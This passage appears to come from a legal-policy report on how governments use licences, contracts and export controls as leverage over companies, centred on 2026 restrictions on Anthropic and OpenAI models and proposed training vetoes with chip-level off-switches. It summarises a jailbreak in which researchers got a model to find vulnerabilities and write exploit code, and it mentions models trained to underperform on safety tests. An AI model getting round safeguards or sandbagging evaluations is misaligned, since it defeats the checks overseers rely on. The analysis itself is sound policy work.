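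In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the Court borrowed a balancing test from *Pickering*, a 1968 case about a public-school teacher. Judges weigh the supplier's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services well, with some deference to the government's judgment as a customer. A county could probably drop a public-relations firm that attacked its policies, but Umbehr's opinions had no bearing on his work collecting trash. Lin held that this test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic and that the company would have won even if it did.

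Both 1996 cases involved suppliers with an existing government relationship. In *Umbehr* the Court expressly left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. A new bidder would also struggle to prove its case, as Amazon did over JEDI.

### Conditions and permits

The government need not offer a grant, job or contract, but it may not withhold one because the applicant exercises a constitutional right. Lawyers call this the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions and usually cite *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), about a Texas college teacher who had criticised his employers. The doctrine is hard to apply because every funding programme has conditions, and some of them limit speech.

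Congress required groups that took federal money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded work. But officials may define what their own programme pays for, and in 1991 the Court let them bar doctors in a family-planning programme from counselling patients about abortion.

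The doctrine seems to fit the Paramount merger well, because the company promised the FCC an ombudsman for complaints about its news. But the FCC could reply that Paramount offered the ombudsman voluntarily and that the role served viewpoint diversity. When the Supreme Court upheld the agency's rules for radio networks in 1943, it said that choosing licensees by their political views would raise a wholly different issue. No judge has had to decide whether the ombudsman was a voluntary step toward viewpoint diversity or the kind of political selection the Court described.

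Courts also limit prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop speech before it happens, including licence requirements. *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the case about newspaper boxes, lets a publisher challenge a permit law that gives an official unlimited discretion, without first applying for a permit and being refused. The dissenters argued that the city could have banned the boxes altogether, so the permit law took no right away from publishers. The four justices in the majority answered that even if a city could ban everyone, it could not let the mayor choose who may speak.

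*Lakewood* covers only permits closely connected with expression, which leaves out most building permits and probably most merger reviews and export licences. Whether it could cover permits to train an AI model depends partly on whether training counts as speech. Broadcasting is plainly expression, but courts have accepted the vague public-interest standard for broadcast licences since 1943 because frequencies are scarce.

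*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerns procedure. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set three requirements for film censorship:

- The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing position.
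- The court must decide promptly.

These rules limit delay directly, and regulated firms would benefit greatly from them. But the Court has since relaxed them for licensing schemes that do not depend on the content of speech. They also fit broadcast renewals badly, because a station stays on the air while the FCC considers its application.

### Deals that nobody challenges

A federal court can rule only on a dispute between opposing sides, and a settlement ends the dispute. Paramount wanted its merger and the FCC approved it, so neither had anything to appeal. A commissioner who dissents can publish her objections but cannot challenge the decision in court.

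In *Vullo*, the insurers settled, but the NRA could still sue because it was a separate organisation whose own speech was under attack. In the Paramount deal, the company that made the concession was also the broadcaster. A CBS journalist who sued over the new arrangements would face the objection that an employer may decide what it broadcasts. Viewers would also struggle to sue, because the Court in *Murthy* rejected the idea that people can sue over the suppression of speech merely because they might have wanted to hear it.

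### Waiting for an agency to decide

Courts normally review an agency's final decision, not the steps towards it. Standard Oil of California tested this rule after the FTC accused it and other oil companies of unfair competition in 1973. The company said the agency had too little evidence and had bowed to political pressure to blame someone for petrol shortages. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the company had to go through the agency's proceedings first, because the cost and disruption of defending itself did not make the accusation a final decision. The rule protects ordinary investigations, but it also lets officials impose those costs for years without ever having to defend their motives.

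The Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) gives some help to the targets of such demands. First Choice is a religious group in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2023 the state's Democratic attorney general, Matthew Platkin, sent it a subpoena for 28 categories of documents, including the names, phone numbers and employers of many of its donors. His office had received no complaints about the group from the public. Because the subpoena had no force until a state judge enforced it, the lower federal courts held that First Choice had not yet been harmed.

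All nine justices disagreed. Gorsuch wrote that donors would hesitate and the group would soften its advocacy from the moment the demand arrived until the state withdrew it. He quoted an earlier justice's remark that the value of a sword of Damocles "is that it hangs—not that it ...". The opinion also cited a 2025 ruling against Texas's Republican attorney general, who had demanded records from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press.

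The decision settles only who may sue. It distinguishes *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which opponents of an Army surveillance programme could not sue because they objected only to its existence. ABC resembles First Choice, because the FCC addressed its renewal order to ABC's eight stations. A small broadcaster that drops a story after reading the FCC's general notice about public-interest obligations is closer to the plaintiffs in *Laird* and probably cannot sue.

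Federal agencies can also argue that a suit is premature or in the wrong court, because Congress often specifies which court may review their decisions and when. The Supreme Court noted that earlier plaintiffs who had to wait for such review had complained only of future harm. ABC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) cites *First Choice* and says that the company's harm has already begun.

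### Slow rulings and little compensation

Even a successful suit may come too late. On 9 May 2018, Lloyd's told its underwriters to drop the NRA. The NRA sued two days later, and the case took almost eight years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | The NRA sues Cuomo, Vullo and her department |
| March 2021 | A district judge lets only the speech claims against Vullo continue |
| September 2022 | The Second Circuit orders their dismissal |
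| May 2024 | The Supreme Court revives them |
| July 2025 | The Second Circuit grants Vullo immunity |
| February 2026 | The Supreme Court refuses a second appeal |

SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records the final refusal, on 23 February. The district judge had dismissed the claims against Cuomo and the department because the Eleventh Amendment shields states from most suits in federal court.

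A preliminary injunction is much faster, but it only stops the official from continuing. It does not compensate for a lost merger, a departed customer or a report that an editor cancelled. The NRA could seek damages from Vullo personally because an 1871 law allows such suits against state officials, but no equivalent law covers federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper said a Border Patrol agent had responded to his complaints by prompting a tax audit. The Supreme Court held that he could not claim damages from the agent for retaliation, even if his account was true.

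A federal official who uses a licence to punish a critic therefore risks an adverse ruling and some bad publicity, but rarely risks losing money. In the earlier bargaining model, this keeps *e*, the official's cost of carrying out a threat, close to zero. Without the rule, officials who feared personal bankruptcy might stop enforcing the law against anyone with good lawyers.

### Claims of national security

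Judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive on security, partly because they cannot see all the intelligence and people could die if they are wrong. That reluctance can make evidence of motive count for less. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), opponents of a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries quoted the president's hostile remarks about Muslims. The Supreme Court considered the remarks but upheld the ban, because the government's security reasons could plausibly justify it on their own. In the ABC case, similar public remarks were the main evidence.

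Courts defer to the government only up to a point. In 2021 a judge suspended the Pentagon's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company after finding the evidence very thin. Part of it was an award Xiaomi's founder had received from the Chinese government. The Pentagon dropped the designation two months later. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington over closely related labels, so a firm can't easily predict how much a court will defer. Exporters are even worse off, because Congress has exempted export decisions from most ordinary court review.

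### One injunction and many agencies

An injunction binds particular officials over particular acts, so a firm that wins one can still face other government action. The order for ABC stopped the early renewals but left the FCC free to open other inquiries, and Anthropic received the export letter in June after winning its first ruling in California. Other firms usually have to bring their own cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that judges generally may not extend an injunction beyond the people who sued, although class actions remain possible.

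The Supreme Court expanded the president's control over agencies on 29 June, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that he may dismiss members of the FTC at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect them, and left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. The FCC's governing statute never expressly protected its commissioners, as The Desk (2026) pointed out, but the ruling removes any argument that custom did. Gorsuch, who joined the majority, cited the FCC chairman's threat of "additional work" over "a network host's on-air remarks" as one example of how freely agencies use their powers, without naming Kimmel or ABC. He warned that a business out of favour with the White House might fend off the FCC and then face an FTC rule against one of its trade practices or a prosecution for a new regulatory crime. He urged the Court to limit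 the lawmaking and judicial powers that Congress has given to agencies.

### Which firms sue

Firms that sued in the recent disputes mostly won at an early stage. All four law firms, ABC and Anthropic persuaded a judge to suspend at least the main measures against them, although Anthropic did not get the same relief from the D.C. Circuit. These cases alone are not enough to conclude that a threatened firm should always go to court.

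But these firms chose to sue, and they had unusually good evidence, including signed orders and social media posts that stated the motive. Suppose officials threaten 50 firms. Ten can show a judge a public threat and have a 90% chance of winning, while the other 40 have only hints and a 20% chance. If only the first ten sue, about nine of them will win, but if all 50 sue, only about 17 will, or roughly a third.

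Firms with strong cases do not always go to court. Paul Weiss settled although the order against it closely resembled the four that judges struck down. Paramount, which had a merger pending, settled a suit that many lawyers thought it could win. Whether a firm fights in court may therefore depend less on the strength of its case than on how long it can do without the government's approval.

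## Government approval of AI model releases since June 2026

Anthropic sued over the supply chain label, but it negotiated when the Commerce Department restricted its two newest models in June 2026. It was able to offer them again in less than three weeks, after making promises about future models. No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model, yet Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a model from the public that summer until officials agreed to its release.

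### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It mainly concerns hacking. The National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by using a classified test of its ability to attack computer systems. Under a "voluntary framework", the developer can let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and officials choose these partners together. The order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else.

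In the same section, Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Adam Conner, a vice president at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's later actions starkly contradict this. But the disclaimer applies only to the section on voluntary review, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump issued the disclaimer.

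### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block many requests related to hacking. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos. A person close to the company, quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

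At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a published rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

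The department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict.

Lutnick did not describe the security problem in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials told the company verbally about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, according to the statement. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,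 but through a statutory process with clear rules.

Amazon researchers reported the jailbreak. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit, even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

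### What Anthropic promised

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. He kept the restriction on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable, although it has fewer safeguards, but only for users the government had vetted.

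Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could bring the restrictions back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

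Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most important new models, staff for joint research and "a significant compute allocation" (time on its computers). Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of joint work.

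These concessions look much more like ordinary regulatory conditions than Paramount's promises about CBS News did. Nearly all of them address the danger officials had cited, and none of the published terms concerns Anthropic's opinions. Computing time is worth money, but the government would need it to test models. The promise about future models is more troubling, because Lutnick kept the power to punish a breach by restricting products already on sale. Anthropic must now cooperate on releases, although the executive order describes such cooperation as voluntary.

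Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Four weeks earlier, the president had said that no such approval was required.

### OpenAI's limited launch

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

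In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company had agreed to the process because it seemed the best route to a wider release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

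OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and no published order required it. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline, and a delay of about two weeks was a minor setback for OpenAI if it meant avoiding the same treatment.

In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order, S&P Global (2026) reported. Although he was answering a direct question about his powers, a developer could reasonably hear the answer as a threat, since he runs the agency that issues export licences.

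### The secret framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was ready but would not describe it, saying that officials did not have to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the legal authority for it and the names of the trusted partners. It sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

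The administration then declined to produce the main documents, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October it withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all. The accompanying index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises, still gives some idea of how the system works:

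- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- Officials sent AI developers 28 messages between 25 June and 17 September naming partners cleared for early access to a model. That is more than two a week.
- For the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to a draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May.

The government had some good reasons for secrecy. A list of the organisations that use Mythos to defend power grids or banks could help an attacker, and officials had taken the partner names from developers' confidential customer lists. The reasons for keeping the procedure itself secret are less clear. Protect Democracy says it does not want the classified tests, which officials could black out. The government also withheld the framework under an exemption for classified information, although the official in August had implied that it was unclassified.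 Officials may have classified it later, but they have not publicly explained the change.

As far as public records show, the framework was still secret in early December and no judge had ruled on the exemptions. Developers that officials have briefed know the rules, while their competitors and customers have to guess. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, writes that outsiders do not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer may still share a model with a foreign government.

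### Is answering a prompt an export?

On 23 June, Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June letter. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers because letting someone abroad use a model is not an export.

The strongest argument for Legion's side is that Fable users never receive the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up most of the model. Giving a foreign national the weights would probably count as releasing technology, but a Fable user's question goes to a server, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions are still on the agency's website, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an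 analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Mayer Brown also points to a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the agency lacks it.

The government's best reply is that access may give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. But the deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can sometimes derive the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if that risk is not enough for a "release", the risk of distillation should not be either.

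The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained the information someone needs to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. The theory would fit an order about particular kinds of answer, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any item they could help to build.

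Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, and neither fits the ban easily. One regulates exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia, which is an odd basis for excluding a Canadian paralegal or a German engineer in San Francisco. The practical defence is that people could evade a ban limited to a few countries, since a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian online. But this reasoning could justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service.

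The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether officials had followed the provision's interagency and public-notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one.

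The government could have avoided some of these problems by putting model weights on the control list. The Biden administration had written a rule to do that, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Sanctions law would have presented a different obstacle, because Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials".

Legion has the better argument under the existing rules, but a judge may never decide the question, because court review of export decisions is very limited and lifting the restriction on 30 June probably left little for a court to order.

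### Security or pretext?

There was a real danger. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was unusually good at hacking and had kept it from the public, and Amazon's researchers had found at least one way around Fable's safeguards. The department lifted the restriction within three weeks, after Anthropic blocked the technique. The administration also limited a model from OpenAI, which had a Pentagon contract and no comparable dispute with officials. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks".

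In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on Protect Democracy's behalf that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company for limiting the use of its technology and has not earned the public's trust. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic three months before the letter. OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties three days after its launch.

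The difference in timing may explain that. Once hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, officials who believed it was dangerous had a reason to act fast. But they could have asked Anthropic to pause Fable first. The administration says the company had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, while a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials first contacted the company on the day of the letter. If both accounts are true, Anthropic may have dismissed Amazon's concerns without knowing that the government was about to act.

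Conner, a strong critic of the new system, concedes that the action "may have been legitimate or even similarly carried out by another administration". The public evidence fits a sincere but hasty security decision better than a plan to punish Anthropic. Officials who wanted revenge would have had little reason to give the models back so soon or to limit their demands almost entirely to hacking. The officials involved may still have been quicker to believe the worst of Anthropic because they disliked it, but evidence of that would be hard to find.

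The four House members asked for several records that would help settle the matter, such as the technical evaluations behind the letter. The table also includes internal messages and decisions about trusted partners, which the members did not request.

| Evidence | Would support a security motive | Would suggest a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation of Fable | Officials finished it before 12 June and found a danger that other models lacked | Officials wrote it afterwards, or never did |
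| Tests of rival models | Officials restricted every model that failed | Rivals failed and stayed on sale |
| Earlier contacts with Anthropic | Officials asked for a fix and the company refused | The company had no chance to respond |
| Internal messages | Officials discussed the jailbreak and likely attackers | Officials discussed the Pentagon dispute or Anthropic's politics |
| Choice of trusted partners | Similar applicants got similar answers | The administration's friends did better |

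The first row matters most, because the Pentagon's own risk memorandum helped Anthropic win the supply chain case in California. Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department should explain what its evaluation found before 12 June that justified taking the model away.

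### Who gains from the discretion

AI developers may be victims of this system, but the law professor Benton Heath argues in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the largest of them could also profit from it. He takes the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit their control over points that other people's money or data must pass through. In Heath's account, the second Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling such points, which it can use to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

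A voluntary review works only if developers take part, and Heath thinks the leading ones have good reasons to. They have bet billions of dollars on AI and want protection from competitors. If they decide with the White House who gets the newest models, they can keep smaller firms out while looking responsible. A company confident of its influence may prefer this to a statute that treats everyone alike. Heath notes that OpenAI published its own policy proposals on the day of the executive order, which also implied a network of government-approved partners.

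The index of withheld records gives his argument some support. Officials chose the trusted partners from lists of the developers' customers, so a company may have to be a customer of a leading developer to get early access. The law firm A&O Shearman, which made one of the 2025 agreements with Trump, was soon advising companies to approach agencies "proactively" about becoming trusted partners.

But both leading developers lost sales while officials restricted their models, and both complained. Anthropic has since asked for legislation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Heath assumes that a company can count on its access to officials, and the Fable letter must have made that harder to believe.

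Conner describes two ways a president could abuse the system. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, giving one party better AI for its campaign. Or the president could delay one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Conner also finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model will say as a condition of release. He offers no evidence that any of this has happened. But a competitor or a voter would have no way to find out while the framework and the list of partners remain secret.

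## Whether a veto over AI training would give the same leverage

The officials who restricted Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 could hold back only existing models. A training veto would act months earlier, and a developer blocked by it would have no new model to sell. No American statute gives officials this power, and Congress has been slow to pass any law on advanced AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

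Some proposals come close to a veto. Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). These proposals mostly concern finished models. Researchers have also designed ways to control training itself, either by legally requiring a licence before a large run or by making chips that won't work without a key.

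### A licence before a large run

The arithmetic operations used to train a model can be counted, so a law can require a licence for any training run above a set number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a rule might grow out of milder ones. Developers would first notify the government of runs above about 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A company that refused oversight could lose the right to collect enough advanced chips for a large run.

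Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, borrow from the rules for new aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. They propose that developers make a safety case, a structured argument that a model will be acceptably safe, before development starts. Regulators could then step in at the training stage, when the developer releases the model's weights, or when it opens the model to users.

### A key in the chips

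A licence on paper needs inspectors to enforce it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build the permission into the hardware by putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary function, such as routing data, and works like this:

1. The block keeps an allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the chip powers on.
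2. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever holds the authorising key, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The keyholder signs the number and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, raises the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. To escape the system, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 chip. Petrie's calculations mostly assume licences that last a day or less, though licences valid for several days would keep chips running through a network failure.

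Someone holding such a key could halt a company without issuing an order, by not answering its request for renewal. Petrie designed the system to stop a chip when no signal arrives, because a chip in a shielded building might never receive a signal to stop. A 90-day training run on daily licences would need 90 renewals, and the keyholder could make a demand at each one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this control as an advantage. In its version, licence renewals could be automatic in normal times, but a central authority could refuse renewal if a chip had moved to a banned country or was "linked to a disallowed actor". The paper estimates that a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, though it would be easier to get round. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes an option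 in which a chip without a licence slows down instead of stopping.

Petrie leaves open who would hold the key, suggesting domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more adaptable device and warn that whoever sets the rules gains a great deal of control over what people do with the chips, at very little cost. They also distinguish rules that bind every user from operating licences that an authority can deny to one user. According to a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such licences let someone restrict particular devices "more or less arbitrarily".

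A flat cap on the size of training runs would create much less leverage than a licence, because officials could not offer a single firm an exemption in return for favours. Chips could enforce the cap by counting the computations in each run. But a cap would also stop safe runs that exceeded it, which is why many proponents of limits on training prefer a licence.

### The case for acting before training

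Governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Belfield argues that this is untenable if the model could cause serious harm or be stolen. The size of a training run is a crude guide to danger, but it is one of the few things a regulator can know in advance. A review at release also comes too late if the developer is already using a dangerous model internally.

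Mark and Scher point out that the United States has tended to create safety rules after disasters. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, followed a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. People could learn from that crash and make flying safer, but they might get no second chance if they lost control of a system more intelligent than themselves.

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to competitors, so each has a reason to cut back on human oversight. Petrie and colleagues argue that chips that could prove how their owners had used them would let rivals stop together without trusting each other. Petrie's own paper describes a scenario in which a leading laboratory discovers that a common training method produces power-seeking systems able to develop biological weapons. A government with a switch already in the chips could respond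 to such a discovery faster than one that had to pass a law.

Even some opponents of a central AI regulator accept much of this reasoning. Dean Ball, one such opponent, agrees in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse. Ball has since advised the White House and now works for OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

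The best argument for an early veto is that nobody knows before training what a model will do. That uncertainty also makes the veto easy to abuse. Officials would have no model to test and would have to rely on predictions, so one who wants to punish a critic could cite the same uncertainty as one who is honestly worried. Tests during training would supply some evidence, but a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

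### Comparison with existing approvals

The last column of this table is a forecast. It assumes that officials decide each application separately and have some freedom in how they judge the risk.

| | Broadcast licence | Merger review | Export licence | Government contract | Training veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the firm at stake | The stations it owns | The gains from one deal | One product or foreign market | Government sales, plus private customers who follow | The next model, and with it most future sales of a company that sells only AI |
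| How often it needs permission | Every eight years, or when a station changes hands | For each large deal | For each controlled product and destination | For each contract | Once or twice a year by statute; about daily with a chip key |
| Cost of delay | Low at renewal, because stations stay on air | High if financing may lapse | High, because chips go out of date | Moderate | Very high |
| Vagueness of the test | High for transfers, lower for renewals | High at the FCC, lower in antitrust | High | Low for scored bids, high for security exclusions | Probably high |
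| Secrecy | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate | Probably high |
| Speed of court relief | Three months for ABC | Good against antitrust agencies, poor against FCC delay | Very poor | 17 days for Anthropic in California; none in Washington | Unknown, but judges would probably defer on security |
| Number of firms | Many | Many | Many exporters, few leading chip designers | Thousands | Five to ten |
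| Firm's bargaining power | Its audience | It can drop the deal | It can sell elsewhere | High if its product is hard to replace | High for the industry, lower for one developer |

The biggest difference is how much a company could lose. Disney would still have films and theme parks if ABC lost its eight stations. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly from AI models, and many of their customers can switch to a better model. Google is safer because its advertising revenue could support it while a training run was delayed. A veto would therefore give officials the most leverage over companies that do little besides AI.

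A government also has more leverage over a firm that must apply for approval often. ABC's licences would normally have protected it for years, but an AI developer would always have another training run that needed approval. Going by Parrillo's evidence, this would make the developer reluctant to sue.

Some secrecy would be unavoidable, since a public test for dangerous abilities could teach people how to cause harm. Developers also want to hide their training plans from competitors. A company that thought the government had refused it permission for political reasons might therefore have to choose between proving this in public and protecting its trade secrets.

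Developers would have more bargaining power than most firms that need an approval, and that could offset some of these disadvantages.

### The cost of a delay

If a developer buys a $10 billion cluster of chips and writes it off evenly over four years, the chips lose about $6.8 million of value a day. A 30-day hold on training would cost about $205 million if the chips stood idle. The $16 million that Paramount paid Trump would cover less than two and a half days of idle time.

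A statutory veto on one training run would still let the developer use the chips to answer customers' questions. If that recovered 70% of their value, the hold would cost about $62 million. A key that switched off the chips entirely would prevent this use. The calculation leaves out wages, interest, rent and any savings on electricity.

The company would also fall behind its rivals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how far behind a company would fall at that pace if its models stopped improving while its rivals' models continued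 to improve.

| Length of hold | Chips idle | 70% of their value recovered | Rivals' task length, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $205 million | $62 million | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | $616 million | $185 million | 1.8 times |
| 180 days | $1.23 billion | $370 million | 3.1 times |

ABC got its injunction slightly more than 90 days after it sued. If an AI developer won in court just as quickly, its rivals' models might by then be able to complete tasks almost twice as long.

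This comparison overstates the loss somewhat, because the company could continue its research and improve its existing models with smaller runs. METR's measure is also based largely on software tasks and does not translate directly into sales. But even a small commercial loss could matter. For a developer with sales of $20 billion a year, losing 1% of a year's sales would cost about as much as leaving the cluster idle for a month.

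Two things could reduce the harm that a veto over training does to a developer. A developer can apply for approval while it is still building the cluster, so a regulator who decides on time may cause no delay. And if officials paused every developer together, none would fall behind its domestic rivals, so the leverage comes from officials' freedom to hold up one company while the others continue.

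### What an officeholder might ask for

The most valuable concession could be a change in what a model tells its users about politics. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) reports that over the past year the federal government has used executive orders, purchasing rules, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to try to influence the values in AI models. Developers write many of those values into documents that they use to shape a model's behaviour. An official who obtained one change to such a document could affect millions of conversations, whereas pressure on a broadcaster affects one newsroom.

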